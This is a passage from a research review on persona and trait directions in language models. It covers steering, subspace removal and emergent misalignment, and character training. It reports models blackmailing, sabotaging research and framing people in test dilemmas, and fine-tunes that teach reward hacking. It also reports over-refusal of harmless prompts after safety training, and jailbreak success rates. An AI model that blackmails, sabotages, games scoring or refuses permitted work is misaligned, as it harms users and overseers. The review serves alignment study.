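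At a correlation of 0.91, the text leaves about 17% of the variance in the weight cosines unexplained. Random starts can explain little of this, because the cosine tables from three different starts correlated above 0.995 with one another. The rest could reflect how Qwen organises traits, or information in the answers that a small embedding model misses. Comparing the two Qwen models would help, since they learned from identical text. If the unexplained variation was similar in both and persisted with a better text embedding, that would be evidence of structure that comes from the models rather than the text.

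Until someone finds such a remainder, recovering Big Five-like factors from adapters is not evidence that the model has those traits as separate dimensions. This includes the 134-adapter study, whose draft does not repeat the comparison with text. Embedding the study's training answers is the most important missing control, and it would take little compute.

### From weights to behaviour

Similar weight changes matter for a model's character only if they change its behaviour. In the Qwen2.5-3B run, a judge compared each adapter's answers with the original model's and picked the adapter's as showing more of the trait 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The average effect was modest, even though the adapters formed a well-organised structure.

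Moving the weights further had clearer effects. The first unrotated component in that run explained 22.8% of the variance and ranged from adjectives such as "careful" and "helpful" to "sloppy" and "unintelligent". The researcher added it to the model's weights in the undesirable direction, at four times the length of a typical adapter. Of the resulting answers, 12.5% were misaligned but coherent, compared with none for a control direction of the same length. The percentages suggest only about 32 answers per condition, so 12.5% is about four answers.

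None of the five rotated factors had the same effect. Two produced some answers that met the same criteria, but these were full of filler words or manic exaggeration and were not harmful. Rotation had largely removed the good-to-bad factor. However, rotation changes only the axes, so the direction that combines several undesirable traits is still in the space. Moving a model along it may cause misalignment that carelessness or coldness alone would not.

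If traits were independent dials, the effects of two of them should add up. The researcher tested this on Qwen3.5-4B with ten mixtures of Big Five axes, such as extraversion plus agreeableness, each computed from Goldberg's adjectives. A judge scored the answers on five seven-point scales. If dA and dB are the changes in scores from each axis alone, the miss is

miss = d(A + B) − (dA + dB)

The persona-curvature wiki's *Additivity of the Big Five steering axes* concludes that the coordinates do not compose, because the median prediction error was 53% of the predicted change and about 2.5 times the judge's measurement noise (0.78 against 0.32).

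Measurement probably causes part of the miss. The noise figure is for one set of scores, but the miss combines at least three. If the errors are independent and the prediction is a plain sum, the noise in the miss would be about √3 × 0.32 = 0.55. A plain sum would also predict too large a change, because the researcher scaled every mixture to the length of a single axis. A mixture of two axes at right angles then contains only 71% of each, so even a perfectly additive model would seem to fall 29% short of the prediction unless the prediction was scaled down too. The scales also stop at 7, and the original model already scored 5.7 on conscientiousness.

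The individual results do not support the wiki's suggestion that reinforcing mixtures add up and opposing ones do not. The largest miss, 184%, came from agreeableness plus conscientiousness. Agreeableness minus intellect, one of the two opposing mixtures, missed by a fairly typical 47% to 72%.

This result can be reconciled with *Persona Cartography*. Baines and colleagues found that the two intended traits combined roughly as expected while the other three were harder to predict, and the 53% figure includes errors on all five traits. They also told the teacher to keep the other traits constant, whereas an axis averaged from adjectives includes whatever else those adjectives imply. Both experiments suggest that traits can be adjusted together, but with side effects that can't be fully predicted from adjusting each trait alone.

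The trait factors also miss some kinds of training that matter for safety. The persona-curvature wiki's *Behaviour and interventions* summarises an experiment in which the researcher fine-tuned the model to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored, and trained an honest version for comparison. The two weight changes were 77 degrees apart, so the models had learned different things. But each moved only about 1% as far along the trait dimensions as an ordinary trait adapter. Either the training did not affect the model's character, or it changed it almost entirely outside the dimensions that the trait adjectives define.

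## Intervention experiments on persona directions

A map of traits can show which directions vary together, but not whether any of them affects a model's behavior. Suppose that training on bad advice moves a model equally far along two directions, one for recklessness and one for a confident tone, and that only recklessness makes its answers harmful. Across many such fine-tunes, projections onto the two directions will predict harm equally well. Adding each direction separately to the original model will show the difference, because only the recklessness direction will produce harmful answers.

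A factor may drive several traits or only summarize how they correlate. If it drives them, raising it by one unit should raise each trait by its loading, so the loadings, which come from correlations alone, would predict the side effects of an intervention. If the factor is only a summary, steering along it could change one trait without changing the others. Most experiments test only whether a direction changes one overall score, as when researchers steered with persona features, removed a valence direction or added weight directions.

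An intervention also needs a control, since a large enough change to the activations in any direction can disrupt a model. Researchers who add a direction usually compare the effect with that of adding a random vector of the same length. Those who remove a direction, by subtracting each activation's component along it, compare the effect with that of removing a random subspace of the same dimension.

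### A persona subspace found before fine-tuning

Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf tested both addition and removal in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and Nadaf extracted the directions before any harmful fine-tuning, so they could not be a by-product of it. The extraction had four steps:

1. The model writes an answer under a neutral system prompt.
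2. It reads that answer twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the same speaker as carefully cautious.
3. Nadaf subtracts one set of activations from the other and averages the difference over the answer's tokens.
4. From many such differences, Nadaf keeps the four directions that capture the most variation.

Both readings use the same text, so differences in length, rudeness or content cancel out, which they don't in the usual method for extracting persona vectors. The two system prompts still differ, so the directions may partly encode that the prompt described a reckless speaker.

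Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, which gave four subspaces of four dimensions each. If u₁ to u₄ and v₁ to v₄ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two of them, their overlap is

overlap = ¼ Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)²

The overlap score equals 1 for identical subspaces and averages 4/5,120, or 0.00078, for random subspaces in a model with 5,120 dimensions. The average across the six pairs of domains was 0.513, which is 657 times the random figure. That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because subspaces for formal versus casual style, which Nadaf extracted in the same way, overlapped even more (0.801).

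Comparing the persona and style subspaces directly gives a better argument that the persona subspace is not just style. The part of the persona subspaces that the four domains share had an overlap of only 0.182 with the corresponding part for style, and 0.097 with the one for topic. The model therefore represents recklessness in much the same way in a medical answer and in code, and not mainly as a tone of voice. Testing a contrast between two other characters, such as a shy one and an outgoing one, would show whether the subspace is specific to recklessness or represents almost any description of a speaker.

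### Removing and adding the subspace

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice. Without any intervention, it gave misaligned answers to 27.7% of unrelated questions. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout training, the model gave no misaligned answers in any of the 83 groups of questions. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

The random control is weaker than it looks because four random dimensions hold on average less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length, so removing them hardly changes the activation. Nadaf acknowledges that the persona subspace holds a different share. Removing the style subspace would be a fairer comparison. A more convincing control tested whether removing the persona directions worked by disturbing the assistant's character in general, which was possible because they had an average cosine of 0.565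 with the Assistant Axis. Nadaf made the directions perpendicular to that axis and repeated the experiment, and the rate was again 0.0%.

In the opposite experiment, Nadaf added the persona component to the original model, which had no harmful training. As the dose increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers. At the highest of these doses, the model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of eight standard questions.

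This result is less surprising if the directions partly encode the prompt, because adding them would then work much like telling the model to be reckless. The removal experiment avoids this weakness because no prompt asked for recklessness during training, and the misalignment did not form without the subspace.

The timing of the removal also mattered. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, while the model was writing its answers, misalignment fell by about 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). A model that is already misaligned may have other ways to express misalignment, or the later intervention may be less thorough. According to Nadaf, Chen and colleagues met a related problem when they penalised movement along a trait's direction during training, because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

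Nadaf also tried preventing the weight updates from writing along the subspace, but this had no effect (26.6% misaligned answers, compared with 26.7%). Removing the persona component from the weight change after fine-tuning was just as ineffective, because that component made up only 0.3% of the change. The directions in which training changes the weights evidently differ from the directions in which those changes shift the activations. A factor analysis of adapters could therefore recover the correct trait structure and still be a poor guide to which weights to edit.

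### What the removal took away

Removing the subspace also eliminated the behaviour the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The model's adherence to its narrow task fell from 90.2% to zero, exceeding the maximum drop of five percentage points that Nadaf had set in advance.

Part of this follows from how Nadaf measured adherence. The task was to give reckless advice, and Nadaf used the same judge's alignment score for both the task and the unrelated questions, so a model that gives only good answers must fail the task. But the removal may have taken away the model's ability to represent any bad character, in which case it would also write unconvincing villains in fiction. A related intervention had that side effect. When Nadaf kept training from changing the weight directions that several harmful fine-tunes share, the model's tendency towards misaligned answers fell. Its preference for in-character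 answers when asked to depict a capable wrongdoer also fell, from 9.31 to 3.50 on a log-probability scale, compared with 9.56 under a random constraint.

All the experiments used one model, and its answers did not show the usual contrast between plain and educational insecure code. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes, models trained on educational insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, slightly more often than those trained on plain insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%). A difference in the expected direction appeared only in the first training step, where plain insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more strongly than educational code did. Harmless chat data also pushed the model towards misaligned answers, with a higher cosine than insecure code.

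Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt also reduced misalignment in Qwen models of two other sizes by removing a persona direction during training. But when they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction during training, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that steering away pushes the model below its normal position on the direction, and that training compensates by pushing it back up.

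Nadaf's results support one shared structure behind reckless behaviour in several fields, but they don't show that this structure is a single dimension. Nadaf removed all four directions together, so one of them may have produced the whole effect, or each may have produced a different part. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a single misalignment score, but they could by removing one direction at a time and scoring deception, cruelty and carelessness separately. The contrast between reckless and cautious speakers also provides little evidence about careful, deliberate misalignment.

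### Steering the Big Five

A direction that detects a trait well can still be poor at changing it. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters and explain each answer. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations served as a description of the character. The model then used each description to answer ten ordinary questions in character, and the researchers recorded its activations. A regression on these activations gave one direction per trait.

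Before running the regression, Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score. Ten items on a five-point scale allow only 41 different scores, so the regression had at most 41 averages to fit. An activation has thousands of coordinates, so some direction will fit those averages perfectly. The useful evidence comes from new material, where the directions cleanly separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, most accurately in the middle and later layers.

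Steering gave mixed results. In one test, the model saw ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and picked the five that suited it best. Adding the extraversion direction changed its choices as expected, though half the statements came from the questionnaire used to derive the direction. In open-ended writing, the effect was small, and a character description in the prompt could easily override it. Frising and Balcells added the direction at the last token of the input, so its influence may also have faded over a long answer.

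*The Steerable Self* (2026) compares steering methods in small Llama chat models. Adding a difference between mean activations was the most consistent way to both raise and lower the Big Five traits, and it raised a judge's average scores by about 25% at the best layer. Neither steering with a trained probe (a classifier or regression that predicts a trait from the activations) nor removing the trait's direction worked reliably.

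The earlier example of calmness and dependability shows why a probe can fail. Each unit of calmness added (1, 0.5) to the activation and each unit of dependability (0.5, 1), and the regression direction for calmness was (1, −0.5). In terms of the two traits, that direction is

(1, −0.5) = 1.67 × (1, 0.5) − 1.33 × (0.5, 1)

Steering along the probe's direction raises calmness by 1.67 units but lowers dependability by 1.33. The minus sign that helps the probe causes this drop in steering. Steering along the difference in means, (1, 0.5), raises only calmness. So the low overlap that Frising and Balcells found between their five directions is poor evidence for five independent traits. They also extracted the direction of greatest variance for each trait, and these directions tended to align across traits. They could not say whether the model encodes several independent factors or one shared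 structure with small deviations.

Attempts to steer several traits at once suggest that the traits interact. According to *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), changing one Big Five trait shifts the activations so much that a probe for the next trait no longer fits, and the model can become incoherent. The paper proposes training each new probe on activations shifted by the earlier steering. Traits also differ in how well they respond when steered individually. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) steered with sparse autoencoder features that correlate with the Big Five and found the most reliable changes in conscientiousness and neuroticism.

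*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that style cues and simple traits such as power-seeking respond well to steering, while complete identities respond poorly. If a character were mostly a position on one dimension, a single vector should steer it about as well as it steers a trait. The poor response is consistent with a space of several dimensions, but it could also arise because a character includes beliefs and memories that no trait direction would supply.

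### Training on personality statements

If traits share a structure, training a model on one trait should change others, including traits that never appear in the training data. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained models to agree with 45 statements expressing conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 expressing malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They then tested whether the models answered harmful requests.

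The training used an adversary inside the model. For each statement, the procedure searches for the small change δ to the activations h that does most to produce the wrong answer, then adjusts the weights θ so that the model answers correctly anyway:

min over θ of [max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(h + δ)]

In Llama 3 8B, the success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 17% to 5%, and that of TAP, an automated search for prompts that get past refusals, fell from 26% to 6%. When Le and colleagues reversed the target answers, TAP succeeded 38% of the time, and most other attacks also worked better than on the original model. So the content of the answers mattered, as expected if good character and refusing to cause harm share a dimension.

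Another explanation is that the training made the models reluctant to answer at all. The Llama model refused 97.3% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The follow-up, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), reports less of this over-refusal. Its version of Qwen3-8B refused 66% of such prompts, compared with 53% for the original model, and still resisted nearly every attack.

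But the follow-up also weakens the case for a shared trait structure. Its main version used only undesirable statements, such as "I insult people", and the correct answer was always "I do not agree with this statement", so a model could learn to reject things in general. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on reversed answers, randomly shuffled answers and traits with no obvious link to safety, such as artistic interests. All of these models eventually resisted attacks, though they lost much more of their general knowledge in the process. Resistance to attacks is therefore not by itself evidence that the training reached a trait of good character, since a damaged model may also fail to write a usable harmful answer.

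Relevant traits and consistent answers preserved the model's abilities, which is some evidence that their content matters. Merzouk and colleagues propose comparing the direction the model learns for disagreeing with bad traits to its direction for refusing harmful requests. If the two directions coincide, the method mostly strengthens refusal. A test of several dimensions would also have to check whether the trained models became more orderly, kinder and calmer in ordinary tasks, and whether training on one of those traits alone changed the other two.

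### Good training that spreads and good training that doesn't

Anthropic has run similar tests on much larger models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They compared several kinds of training data:

| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
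| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data resembled the test least, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about dilemmas similar to the test's, and the model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on the similar dilemmas improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment on the audit's held-out measures.

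A control that skipped the final step in preparing the advice helps explain the difference. In that step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without it, the misalignment rate was 19%, so giving advice about ethics is not enough. The values the adviser shows in the answers seem to matter more.

Training on stories and documents had a similar effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on texts about Claude's constitution and on fiction about admirable AI systems, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Few of the texts resembled the blackmail test. The improvement also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

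These results fit the persona selection model. They also fit a single good-to-bad dimension but don't establish one, because Kutasov and colleagues did not measure persona directions or score separate traits. The change also affected some characters more than others. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models' answers about what Claude believes still differed from their answers about what they themselves believe.

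Lindsey (2026), describing Anthropic's experience in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a remark in a statement of research priorities, so it carries less weight than a controlled comparison, but it agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found for training on similar dilemmas. Such narrow effects should be rare if every kind of character training moved a model along one broad dimension.

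Bad behaviour seems to spread more easily than good behaviour, since training on a few thousand examples of insecure code can affect a model's answers on any subject. This may be because the model already behaves well before that training. An example of an assistant refusing to blackmail someone is expected, so it carries little new information about the assistant's character, whereas an example of it hiding a security hole is unexpected. This would also explain why a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned version of GPT-4o, since good behaviour was unexpected from that model. A single dimension could produce this asymmetry, because training would move a model further when the data lie far from the model's current position.

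The links between traits may depend on earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. This result is hard to explain if all models inherit a fixed dimension from human writing. It suggests that a developer can change which other traits a model picks up from a given example, and that the same example might affect two companies' models differently even if their persona directions were arranged the same way beforehand.
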